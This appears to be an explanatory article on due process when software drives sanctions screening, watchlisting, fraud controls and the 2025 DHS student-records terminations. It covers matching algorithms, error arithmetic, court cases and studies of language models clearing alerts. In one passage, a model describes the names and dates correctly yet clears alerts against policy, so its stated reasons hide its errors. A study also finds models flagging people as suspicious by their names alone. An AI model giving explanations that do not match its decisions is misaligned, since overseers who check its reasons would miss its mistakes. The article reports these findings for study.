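# Due process safeguards when AI systems drive listing and screening decisions

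## Lists, screening and blocks, and what due process asks of them

Governments keep lists of people and companies they have sanctioned or suspect of terrorism. Banks, airlines and public agencies check the people they deal with against those lists, and also score customers and claimants for fraud risk. Anyone the software flags can lose access to a bank account, a flight or a welfare payment, sometimes within seconds and sometimes by mistake. In American law, due process is the fair procedure that a public authority owes someone it harms in this way. European law has its own rules with much the same purpose.

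The process usually has three steps. First, an authority puts a name on a list (listing), or software gives a person a score. Software then compares customers, passengers or payments with the list (screening) and raises an alert when it finds a possible match or a suspicious case. The last step is blocking, in which someone freezes assets, stops a payment, closes an account or refuses boarding. An alert, block or listing applied to the wrong person is a false positive, and a listed or fraudulent person whom the system lets through is a false negative.

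Lists, screening and blocks do not require artificial intelligence. Much screening software only compares fields in two records, such as names and birth dates, using rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, can be used to propose names for a list, match records, score people and clear alerts. Whether a state or a private firm decides at each step depends on the kind of control.

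### Sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs the country's sanctions lists. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), its main list holds thousands of names. OFAC can list a person for conduct, or for a status such as a government post or a close family tie to someone already blocked. Everyone under US jurisdiction must freeze a listed person's property and, with few exceptions, refuse to deal with them.

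Private firms do most of the screening. The regulations don't prescribe a particular method, according to OFAC's *Weak Aliases*, guidance on nicknames that cause many false matches. OFAC's free search tool lets users adjust the threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, but OFAC doesn't recommend a setting. An employee reviews each alert. If the match is real, the firm freezes the property. If the law forbids the transaction but no blocked person has an interest in it, the firm rejects the transaction instead. In either case, the firm reports to OFAC within 10 business days.

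OFAC used to tell firms to call a hotline when they found several similarities between a customer and a list entry. In the September 2026 revision, which *OFAC FAQ 5* reproduces, the office declines to confirm potential matches or false positives and leaves the judgment to the firm. OFAC also lets a firm that froze property through mistaken identity release it and report the release. A private employee therefore decides whether a given customer is the person the state listed.

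*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes how banks divide the work of reviewing alerts, almost all of which are false. A level-1 analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the list entry and clears the alert if they plainly differ. Alerts the analyst cannot clear go to a level-2 investigator.

Language models, the software behind chatbots, have done well at the matching step in tests. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that they produced 92 percent fewer false positives and caught 11 percent more true matches than the best conventional method. The test used company names and street addresses, many of them deliberate near-misses, and the models ran more than 10,000 times slower than the older software. On *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark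 of sanctions records, language models scored 98 to 99 percent, against 91.3 percent for a rule-based matcher. Models have done less well at investigations. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reported a best pass rate of 43 percent among 14 models tested on anti-money-laundering cases.

### Travel watchlists

The FBI keeps the US government's terrorist watchlist, and other agencies nominate people for it under a reasonable suspicion standard. The no-fly list is a small part of it. Airlines send each passenger's name, date of birth and gender to the Transportation Security Administration, a federal agency, which checks them against the list and tells the airline whether it may issue a boarding pass. The government therefore makes every decision behind a refusal, even though airline staff deliver it at the desk.

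That comparison is data matching. Machine learning can be used earlier, when analysts use software to look for patterns in travel, phone or financial records and propose people for a list. In the European Union, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares it with police databases and with criteria set in advance. A traveler who is on no list can therefore still trigger an alert if their booking resembles those of past offenders.

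### Fraud controls

Fraud controls often work without any official list. A bank runs each payment through a model trained on past frauds that scores how suspicious it looks. If the score is above a threshold the bank has chosen, the software holds the payment or passes it to an employee, and repeated alerts can lead the bank to close the account. Benefit agencies use older programs that compare a claimant's declared income with tax records, which is called data matching, and newer ones that rank claimants by risk with a statistical model. The state decides whom to investigate and whose benefits to stop, though a contractor may have written the program.

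An official may still sign each decision but have little influence over it. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government use of AI, gives the example of an applicant with a credit score of 580 and a rule that allows loans only above 580. A loan officer refuses the application, but the score and the rule had already determined the outcome. Responsibility in such a case lies largely with whoever chose the threshold.

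### The parts of due process

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal government and the states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court spelled out what that meant for people on welfare. Before the state cut them off, it owed them:

- timely notice, with the reasons;
- a chance to confront hostile witnesses and to present their own case in person;
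- the help of a lawyer, if they had hired one;
- an impartial decision-maker;
- a decision that rested only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with a statement of the grounds.

Each of these safeguards poses a practical difficulty when the decision started with software. Notice is the most basic, since a customer whose card stops working without explanation has nothing to contest. Landau and colleagues want notice to be detailed enough for people to understand how the agency reached its decision and what they must present to challenge it. In a mistaken identity case, useful reasons would name the list entry and the details that matched, so that the person could show that their birth date or passport number is different. The impartial decision-maker has to be able to consider that answer afresh, because running the same program again on the same data will only produce the same alert.

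Timing causes the most trouble. A hearing before a freeze would best protect people who are wrongly suspected, but it would also give real sanctions targets time to move their money. Huyut cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and recommends that sanctions freezes happen "without delay". Safeguards against a mistaken freeze therefore mostly come afterwards, and a longer wait for them adds to the harm.

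The Constitution also binds only governments. If a bank freezes the wrong customer's account, its obligations to that customer generally come from contracts and statutes, even if it was checking a government list.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts decide how much procedure a person is due using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more information. He replied that the agency had misdescribed his back condition and already had enough evidence that he was disabled. The benefits stopped anyway. He could ask for a hearing afterwards, but the wait from cutoff to decision was more than a year. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his benefits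 stopped.

The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra safeguards would cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so it thought a mistaken cutoff less serious than it would be for someone on welfare. Decisions to end benefits relied mostly on written medical reports, so an oral hearing would add little. Hearings on demand would have been expensive, and the Court noted that the expense might eventually fall on other, deserving claimants. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession and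 was sleeping in one bed.

The test is loose, and the same software can call for different procedures in different settings. The Court counted the possible length of a wrongful deprivation as part of the private interest, so a bank's software holding a payment for an hour weighs much less than years on a no-fly list.

European law provides similar protections through separate rights. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking an individual measure that would adversely affect them, to give them access to their file, and to give reasons for decisions. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the members of the Council of Europe, adds the rights to a fair trial (Article 6), to respect for private life, which covers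 much official use of personal data (Article 8), and to an effective remedy before a national authority (Article 13). European courts commonly ask whether a measure is proportionate to its aim rather than applying the *Mathews* factors, but they also consider the seriousness of the harm and the quality of the safeguards.

### Why most alerts are wrong

The risk of error in the *Mathews* test is something one can calculate for a screening system. The useful quantity is precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Let *p* be the share of true targets among the people screened, *T* the share of those targets whom the software catches, and *F* the share of innocent people whom it flags. Correct alerts then make up *pT* of everyone screened and wrong alerts (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives

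precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 50 of them on a sanctions list, and its software flags 95 percent of the listed customers and 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 47 or 48 listed customers and about 10,000 unlisted ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore just under half of one percent, or roughly one in 210. More than 99 percent of alerts are wrong even though the software correctly clears 99 percent of unlisted customers, because there are 20,000 unlisted customers for every listed one.

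Catching all 50 would hardly change the result. Lowering *F* does more. Cutting false positives by 92 percent, as in Allen and Hatfield's test, would leave about 800 wrong alerts and raise precision to between 5 and 6 percent. For half the alerts to be right, the software could flag no more than one innocent customer in about 21,000. Firms have a reason to tolerate false positives, since a missed match can bring a penalty from the sanctions authority, while a false one mostly causes delay and takes up staff time. Allen and Hatfield note that conventional matching accepts more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives.

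A lawyer defending such a system could say that it wrongly blocks 1 percent of innocent people, while a blocked customer could say that 99.5 percent of its blocks are wrong. *Mathews* involved a similar dispute. Groups supporting Eldridge cited a reversal rate of 58.6 percent among the decisions that claimants had appealed, and the government calculated a rate of 3.3 percent in its brief. The Court held that one must also consider errors among all denials, which came to 12.2 percent, though it warned that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness. The nearest equivalent of a denial in screening is a block, since both are decisions against somebody. On that reading, the error rate should be calculated among the people the system blocks, leaving out the customers it lets through.

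The timing of the block therefore matters. If an agency freezes payments on the alert alone, nearly every freeze in the example affects the wrong person, so even a crude extra check has great value under *Mathews*. If someone compares dates of birth first, the relevant figure is the precision after that comparison.

Huyut's experiment suggests how much such a check can do. He built synthetic customers from the British and EU sanctions lists, ran them through a matcher, and had a fixed rule and three language models clear the alerts. The rule, which discarded alerts with conflicting birth dates, left 18 percent of the wrongly flagged customers for further investigation. The model that cleared the most left 0.4 percent. At those rates, the 10,000 false alerts at the bank above would fall to about 1,800 with the rule or about 40 with the model. Precision would rise to between 2 and 3 percent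 with the rule and to a little over half with the model. Real alerts will not have the same mix as synthetic ones, so this is only a rough guide.

The models also cleared people they should have stopped. They did well on their registered safety test only because 21 of the test records had faulty birth dates. Without those records, the rule missed none of the listed people whom the matcher had flagged, while the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent, which would be about one of the bank's 47 or 48 such people. Huyut would use the models only after a fixed date check, and would send every doubtful name to an investigator.

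Reviewing all 10,000 alerts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours, and for a public agency that burden weighs in the government's favor under the *Mathews* balancing test. Clearing alerts with software reduces the burden, which weakens the government's argument. But it still leaves about 40 innocent customers in the queue with the listed ones, and they can offer a passport or birth certificate only if someone tells them that they are under suspicion and why.

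## How screening software decides that two records are the same person

A passport number would usually show whether two records describe the same person, but many records lack one. The typical record in *OpenSanctions Pairs* has only five fields filled in, and fewer than one in seven includes an alias. Screening programs therefore start with names, which are poor identifiers because many people can share a name and one person's name can have several spellings.

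A typical program standardizes the spelling, searches the list for similar names, scores each candidate and raises an alert when a score reaches the threshold. The program may also compare birth dates and other details, or leave that to whoever reviews the alert.

### Scoring two spellings

Cleaning up the spelling is called normalization. The program converts everything to lower case, strips accents and punctuation, and expands common abbreviations. Programmers write these rules by hand, and they can produce errors. Allen and Hatfield, who wrote 17 replacements for company names and 37 for addresses, point out that "St." can mean Street or Saint.

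Names in Arabic, Cyrillic or Chinese script also have to be transliterated into the Latin alphabet, and countries do this differently. A man who appears on a European list as Abd al-Rahman may be Abdurrahman in a Turkish bank's records. Normalization does not remove that difference. Allen and Hatfield warn that it is less reliable for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common original languages on OFAC's lists. They left individuals' names out of their test because the lists contain so many phonetic transliterations.

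The program then measures how alike the two spellings are. A common measure, edit distance, counts the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Without spaces and hyphens, the two names above become *abdalrahman* and *abdurrahman*. Each has 11 letters, and replacing *a* with *u* and *l* with *r* turns the first into the second, so

similarity = 1 − 2/11 = 0.82

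or 82 on a scale of 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield treat thresholds between 80 and 95 as realistic. At 80 the program would raise an alert, and at 85 it would let the man through. If both records also had the same six-letter surname, there would be two edits in 17 letters and the score would rise to 88. Maria Lopez and Mario Lopez, who are plainly different people, score 90.

Jaro-Winkler, another measure, is based on the letters that appear in roughly the same place in both names, with a bonus for a shared beginning. *Sample screening hit*, a help page from the vendor Salv, compares *rafiq* and *rafik*. Four of the five letters in each name match, all in the same order, so the basic score is the average of 4/5, 4/5 and 1, or 0.867. For each shared opening letter, up to four, the bonus adds a tenth of the gap between the basic score and 1, which brings the score to 0.92. Salv's function gives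 0.9232 because it also uses Soundex, an algorithm that reduces a name to its first letter and a code for the consonants that follow. Both spellings of Rafiq become R120. The two spellings of Abd al-Rahman become A134 and A136, so Soundex would not have matched them.

OFAC's free search tool uses Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, and OFAC added another algorithm in 2021. None of the measures described so far uses machine learning.

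Screening software can compare names using embeddings. A model trained on large amounts of text turns each name into a long list of numbers, and similar names get similar lists. The program treats each list as a direction in space and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can link a Cyrillic spelling to a Latin one even though the two share no letters.

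Thresholds from different products are not comparable. OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned people and politicians, offers several algorithms to firms that use its data. Its *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default threshold of 0.7 and says firms that want fewer false positives in sanctions screening could raise it to 0.8 or 0.85. It suggests 0.5 for one of the older algorithms, which produces lower scores. A regulator therefore learns little from a bank's threshold without knowing which algorithm the bank uses.

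### Checking the rest of the record

Exact namesakes get a perfect name score, so only other details can separate them. OpenSanctions' current default algorithm lowers the score when the birth date, country, gender or address conflicts, but this only helps if both records contain the detail. *OpenSanctions Pairs* describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who are both called Khalid Mehmood. They have different fathers, national identity numbers and home cities, but an older OpenSanctions matcher still scored them 0.98 out of 1.

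OFAC recommends that firms handle an alert in six steps, which *OFAC FAQ 5* reproduces in full:

1. Find out whether the alert concerns an OFAC list. Screening tools also search other agencies' lists and the vendor's own.
2. Find out whether it concerns a listed name, or something else such as a country under sanctions.
3. Compare the whole list entry with everything known about the customer, and ask for more documents if necessary.
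4. If several details match and nothing rules the person out, follow the firm's procedures for likely matches and check whether a license or exemption applies.
5. Freeze the property or reject the transaction, as the regulations require.
6. Report to OFAC, and keep records of the investigation and the information behind the conclusion.

The third step matters most to people whose names resemble a listed name. OFAC asks whether only the first or last name matches, and whether the birth date, identification number, nationality or address is different. It suggests a birth certificate or driver's license as evidence. If the firm can reasonably conclude that the match is wrong, it may go ahead.

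Some rules were firmer in the older version, which treated a match on only one of two or more names, such as the surname, as invalid. In the September 2026 text, this is one of several questions for the firm to weigh. Neither version includes an instruction to tell the customer which entry caused the alert.

Language models can use details that a scoring formula ignores. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system for merging duplicate records on its lists. One model proposes a decision, and another, instructed to act as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the conventional score was 0.97 for two records describing deputy members of the municipal councils of Schlins and Schruns. The system kept the records separate because Schlins and Schruns are different Austrian villages. It has also made mistakes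 that a person would not, such as doubting that a defense minister could later become prime minister.

A bank that cleared alerts this way would have to give the model text about its customers, and the richest source is often the bank's own notes. OpenSanctions doubts that such notes are fit for the purpose. It cites the file that leaked from the British bank Coutts in 2023, in which staff had called the politician Nigel Farage a "disingenuous grifter" alongside his financial details.

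### OpenSanctions Pairs

*OpenSanctions Pairs*, the largest public test of the matching step, contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions' analysts decided about two thirds of the pairs by hand between 2021 and 2025. The rest, such as pairs of records that show the same person holding the same office, were merged automatically when an analyst merged the people they belonged to. About 77 percent of all pairs are true matches.

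The comparison was between OpenSanctions' earlier production matcher, two open language models and seven proprietary ones, on samples of up to 10,000 pairs. The paper calls the older matcher rule-based, but it is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs 18 features such as name similarity and shared identifiers. The headline measure is F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of true matches that a method finds. It flatters the older matcher. With so many true matches in the data, a program that answered "same" every time would score 87. The paper's error counts make it possible to separate the two kinds of mistake:

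| Method | F1 | Different entities wrongly matched | Same entity wrongly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older OpenSanctions matcher | 91.3 | 62% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (open) | 97.8 | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 3% | 8% |

OpenSanctions' older matcher merged more than half of the pairs that it should have kept apart. These were hard cases, because an earlier search had already removed records with little in common. OpenSanctions had also set the threshold at 0.15 so that the matcher would miss almost no true matches, and relied on analysts to remove the false ones.

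All nine language models wrongly matched fewer pairs than the older matcher, though six of them still wrongly matched records more often than they wrongly separated them. Wrong separations typically happened because the models failed to connect names across scripts or treated small discrepancies, such as a birth date one day off, as proof of two different people. The prompt told the models to look for conflicts, which may have encouraged this. Most of the records are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

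### The November 2026 test of language models on alerts

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested the whole screening process from name search to cleared alert, of which matching pairs of records is only one part. He registered his hypotheses and statistical tests before running any model on the study data, so that he could not choose favorable ones afterwards.

One study took 7,103 entries, covering 5,296 people, from the British and EU sanctions lists and built 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people whose names appeared exactly as on the list, as an alias, in a Turkish spelling, with the words reordered, or with typing errors. Half of them had a birth date that matched the list, and half had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were not on the lists. They included namesakes born at least five years before or after the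 listed person, people with the same birth date as a listed person but a different family name, and a general population.

The name search used approximate (fuzzy) string matching with a threshold of 85, and then added embeddings. Fuzzy matching alone raised 5,823 alerts, and the two together raised 7,383. Recall depended heavily on the kind of name:

| Name on the customer's record | Fuzzy matching | With embeddings |
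|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias, or words reordered or dropped | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

Fuzzy matching missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people. Embeddings found 22 of them but also triggered alerts on about 500 additional innocent customers. Reviewers never see the people the search misses, so a bank can find them only by testing cases that score below its alert threshold.

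Huyut then gave each alert to three open-weight language models, which a bank can run on its own computers. A written policy allowed them to clear an alert only if the birth date conflicted with every date on the list or the name was clearly a different one. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants did not count. For comparison, a fixed rule cleared every alert with a conflicting date and escalated the rest to an investigator. These are the results for the alerts from fuzzy matching:

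| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people missed, as registered | Listed people missed, without the faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate every alert | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The percentages exclude the 83 people the search had already missed. The models escalated fewer innocent customers because they could recognize a different family name. The fixed rule looked only at the date, so it escalated everyone who shared a birthday with a listed person and had a similar name. A stricter rule that escalated only exact date matches missed 49 percent of the listed people.

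A model passed the safety test if its miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's. All three models passed the test as registered. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible because he had meant to give none of them a conflicting birth date.

The fault was in the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, it sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth, and if the result fell outside 1 to 28, it set the day to 18. A listed person born on the 30th could become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. This happened to 21 customers. The rule correctly cleared those who had triggered an alert, but the test counted each as a missed sanctions target. The models escalated many of them, against the policy, and the test scored those escalations as correct.

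Without the 21 records, the margin of error for every model's extra misses extended beyond two points, so the test no longer showed that the models were safe enough. Two faulty records had also appeared in the pilot, where they raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8 percent, and Huyut had not investigated them. He left the data as they were and published both analyses. He ran the corrected analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than a registered test would, but the fault in the records is clear.

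The models failed in different ways. Nearly all of deepseek's misses came from treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, a weakness that also appeared in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. Gemma mostly mistook variants of a name for different names. Qwen usually described both the name and the date correctly but cleared the alert anyway. Anyone who checked only its stated reasons would have found nothing wrong, so a safeguard that relies on software to explain its own decisions could miss such errors.

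The test cannot show what share of a real bank's alerts would be correct, because that depends on what proportion of the bank's customers are listed. About one in ten of Huyut's customers was a listed person, compared with one in 20,000 at the example bank in the previous section. Many of the innocent customers were also deliberate near-matches. About 40 percent of the customers flagged by fuzzy matching really were on a list, which no ordinary bank could expect. The comparisons between methods are more informative, although real names and typing errors will differ from computer-generated ones.

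### Whose names cause more false positives

People with common names can expect more false positives, and some groups share fewer surnames than others. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an opinion by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on matching by name alone, cites census figures showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it takes 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. The ten most common surnames in each group account for 16.3 percent of Hispanic people and 4.5 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The pattern is similar for Asian and Black Americans. The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the withdrawal doesn't affect the census figures.

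*Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 record-matching methods, most of them based on machine learning, on eight datasets. The results were unfair when one group's names resembled each other more than other groups' names did, or when the data over-represented some groups. The paper uses the no-fly list to illustrate both problems, though the researchers did not have access to the list itself. If the list over-represents a minority, it contains more names that other members of that minority could be matched to.

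Scripts and transliteration add a different kind of error. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested the small language model Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of names that belonged to the same person. Its accuracy on Marathi questions was 35.1 percent when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5 percent when both were in Devanagari, the script normally used for Marathi. It still rejected almost all pairs that belonged to different people. These errors let listed people through, but they can also harm innocent customers, because a bank that knows its software misses Arabic or Indian names has a reason to lower the match threshold for those names.

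Language models can also treat a name alone as grounds for suspicion. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which deposits on a bank statement might be of foreign origin, giving them only the sender's name. The models flagged 15.7 percent of deposits from people with English names and 74.0 percent of those from people with non-English names. They flagged 92.4 percent when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, and 52.9 percent when the same names were written in Latin letters. The study tested mortgage software with ten names per language, so it only suggests what might happen when a model reviews sanctions alerts.

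Public evidence on actual sanctions alerts is thin. These studies rely on census data, synthetic records, public datasets or a related task, and none counts false positives by ethnicity or language at a working bank. Huyut comes closest, but he shows which listed people the search missed and does not break down the innocent customers by the origin of their names. It is reasonable to expect that people with common Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names face more false positives, but how many more is unknown.

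### Why firms set thresholds low

Firms risk a penalty for a missed match, and weak software can also count against them. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, an annotated copy of OFAC guidance, cites two examples. MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, kept processing payments for blocked people in federal prisons, partly because of what OFAC called "fuzzy logic failures". OFAC treated "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor in the case of Payoneer, a payments company.

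The effect on thresholds follows from simple arithmetic. Let *q* be the chance that a possible match is real, *R* the cost of reviewing a false one, and *M* the expected cost of missing a real one. Raising the alert pays when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*R*, which means

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

If a review cost $20 and a missed match cost $200,000, the firm would save money by reviewing any case with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a true match. These figures are hypothetical, but any large gap between the two costs gives a similar result. The customer's own losses, such as a late rent payment, do not enter the calculation unless the customer can make the firm pay for them.

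With conventional matching, a lower threshold catches more true matches but also produces more false positives. In Allen and Hatfield's test, the choice of threshold mattered less for language models because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100, so a firm could set a high threshold and lose few matches. To save time, Allen and Hatfield suggest using language models only for uncertain pairs, those with a conventional score between 45 and 98.

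Lowering the threshold mainly adds people with similar names, such as a Mario Lopez when the list has a Maria Lopez. Raising it doesn't help people with exactly the same name as a listed person, because they score 100 at any setting. Whether they are cleared depends on the later comparison of details, where the fear of penalties again affects the decision. Under Huyut's policy, a different nationality was not enough to clear an alert, and a missing birth date cannot rule out a match. A customer with the same name as a listed person and no birth date on the payment record would therefore go to an investigator every time.

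## How people are put on lists when software proposes the names

Matching software does not test whether a name belongs on the list. For the US terrorist watchlist, officials are supposed to decide that separately, one person at a time. Other US programs have instead searched a whole population for names and decided afterward what to do with the people they found.

### Getting onto the terrorist watchlist

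Intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement nominate people for the watchlist. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes two routes. Nominations linked to international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of people with those links. The FBI alone handles purely domestic cases. Both routes end at the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, and the center accepts or rejects each name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*, analysts at the counterterrorism center or the FBI vet every nomination before the screening center checks that the record meets minimum standards for evidence and identity.

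Listing someone requires reasonable suspicion that the person is engaging in, has engaged in or intends to engage in terrorism, including preparing or aiding it. Police need more evidence than that to arrest someone, and a criminal conviction requires far more.

The identity minimum is the personal detail, such as a birth date or fingerprints, that a screener needs to tell whether a traveler is the person in the record. The government tightened this requirement in 2023 but keeps its exact contents secret. A strict requirement most benefits people who share a name with someone on a list.

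A record that passes both checks goes into one of several subsets:

| Subset | Test for US citizens and permanent residents | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of violent terrorism that the person is capable of carrying out | No flights to, from or over the United States |
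| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria that the government keeps secret | Extra airport screening, and possibly an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | The same as the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, possible refusal of citizenship or entry |

One more subset holds associates who fall short of reasonable suspicion.

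The US terrorism watchlist grew from about 120,000 people when the government first merged its earlier lists to 1.16 million by 2017, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023). The article's figure of about 2 million comes from a CBS investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported a lower figure of about 1.1 million people for August 2024, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents). The stricter identity rule may explain part of the gap, since it would exclude records with little detail. CBS may also have counted records, while the board counted people.

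Later official figures cover only parts of the list. GAO left the number of US persons out of its August 2025 report because agencies considered it sensitive. In December 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said about 35,000 "narco-terrorists" had been added to the list, roughly 3 percent of the 2024 total. The government had designated drug cartels as terrorist organizations, which made their members candidates for the watchlist. Once a group is designated, the main question about each individual is whether he belongs to it, which is easier to answer from data than whether he is planning an attack.

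Names can also stay on the list too long. National security officials told CBS that some people should probably come off, but that the center lacks the staff to audit every file regularly. GAO gives three ways a record can go wrong: the damaging information proves false, an innocent traveler's details end up in a suspect's record, or the person cuts ties with the suspect whose connection to them got them listed. In each case the listed person may know the facts, but the government generally neither confirms nor denies that anyone is listed.

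### The Student Criminal Alien Initiative

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began comparing the records of foreign students in the United States with a crime database. Its staff called this the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. Officials ran the data matching in batches, and nobody involved described any use of machine learning.

Most public information about the method comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), from an April 29 hearing in *Patel v. Lyons*. Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, told Judge Ana Reyes that 10 to 20 employees, with help from contractors, had run just under 1.3 million names through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database in two to three weeks. No written document set out the initiative. Watson agreed that the database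 includes people who were arrested but not convicted, people ticketed for reckless driving, and missing persons.

The search produced more than 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether each student was the person in the crime record, and just over 6,400 names remained. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, describes the discarded hits as false matches. If that is right, the precision of the first search was about 40 percent. That is far higher than at the example bank, because police records are much more common than sanctions listings.

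After students sued, the government checked identities again and found 23 more false matches, less than half of one percent of the 6,400. By then the list was a very accurate record of which students appeared in the database, but it did not show whether they had broken the terms of their stay.

DHS sent the names to the State Department in batches. Emails in the case show what happened to one batch of 735 students, which included the plaintiff, Akshar Patel:

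- At 4:58 p.m. on April 1, Watson sent the names for review and "any action deemed appropriate".
- At 3:35 p.m. on April 2, the State Department returned them in two groups. It asked DHS how to prioritize revoking the visas that were still valid. For students whose visas had expired, it asked DHS to terminate their records in SEVIS, the database the government uses to track foreign students.
- At 3:50 p.m. a DHS division chief replied with an instruction to terminate everyone in SEVIS.

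Those last 15 minutes come to a little over one second per student. In its email, the State Department had not asked anyone to close the SEVIS records of students with valid visas.

Watson said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case, sorting them by charge and outcome. But the State Department sent back every name DHS had referred, and it revoked more than 3,000 valid visas. AIP found it unclear whether the review had spared anyone. Reyes thought there had been "no process" beyond one email listing the names and another ordering their removal.

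Patel had been cited for reckless driving in Texas. The case was dismissed, and he said he had told government agencies about it at least twice. His SEVIS entry still gave the reason for termination as failure to maintain status, meaning that he had broken the conditions of his stay. The government's lawyer, Johnny Walker, conceded that this was a poor choice from the menu and guessed that whoever chose it needed an option with a text box for the database hit. The choice mattered because the DHS website tells students whose records are terminated for a status violation to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately.

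Walker also told the court that Patel had been lawfully present all along. A visa only permits entry, so a student can keep lawful status after the visa expires. According to the government, the termination was a red flag meant to prompt universities and other agencies to look more closely. Reyes replied that DHS could have written to the universities instead.

Patel received no warning. One of his lawyers, Brad Banias, represented about 125 affected students and knew of none who had. Reyes observed that if someone had written to Patel first, he or his lawyers would have answered that he was in status, and that would have resolved the error. Many students instead got their errors corrected through lawsuits, at their own expense.

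### What the courts decided

ICE, the immigration enforcement agency within DHS, began restoring the records in late April 2025 while it wrote a new policy on terminations. Immigration lawyers told Bloomberg Tax that the same students could lose their records again under the policy, because it appeared to treat a visa revocation as grounds for termination. Courts generally cannot review revocations, so ICE could terminate a record based on a decision that no judge would examine.

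The *Memorandum Opinion* in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, issued by Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on March 18, 2026, gives the fullest account of the law. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer science graduate, had faced a misdemeanor shoplifting charge in Texas, which prosecutors dropped in 2023 after she completed a course and community service. In April 2025 her university told her by letter that ICE had terminated her record because a criminal records check had identified her, but the letter did not name the charge.

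At an earlier hearing in the case, a government witness estimated that DHS started about six terminations in 2024 and about 5,500 between January and early May 2025.

The government first argued that the case was over because ICE had restored the record and had no plans to terminate it again for the same charge. Sooknanan disagreed because the new policy did not stop ICE from repeating the mistake on similar grounds, the termination would remain in the record's history, and Bushireddy's visa was still revoked.

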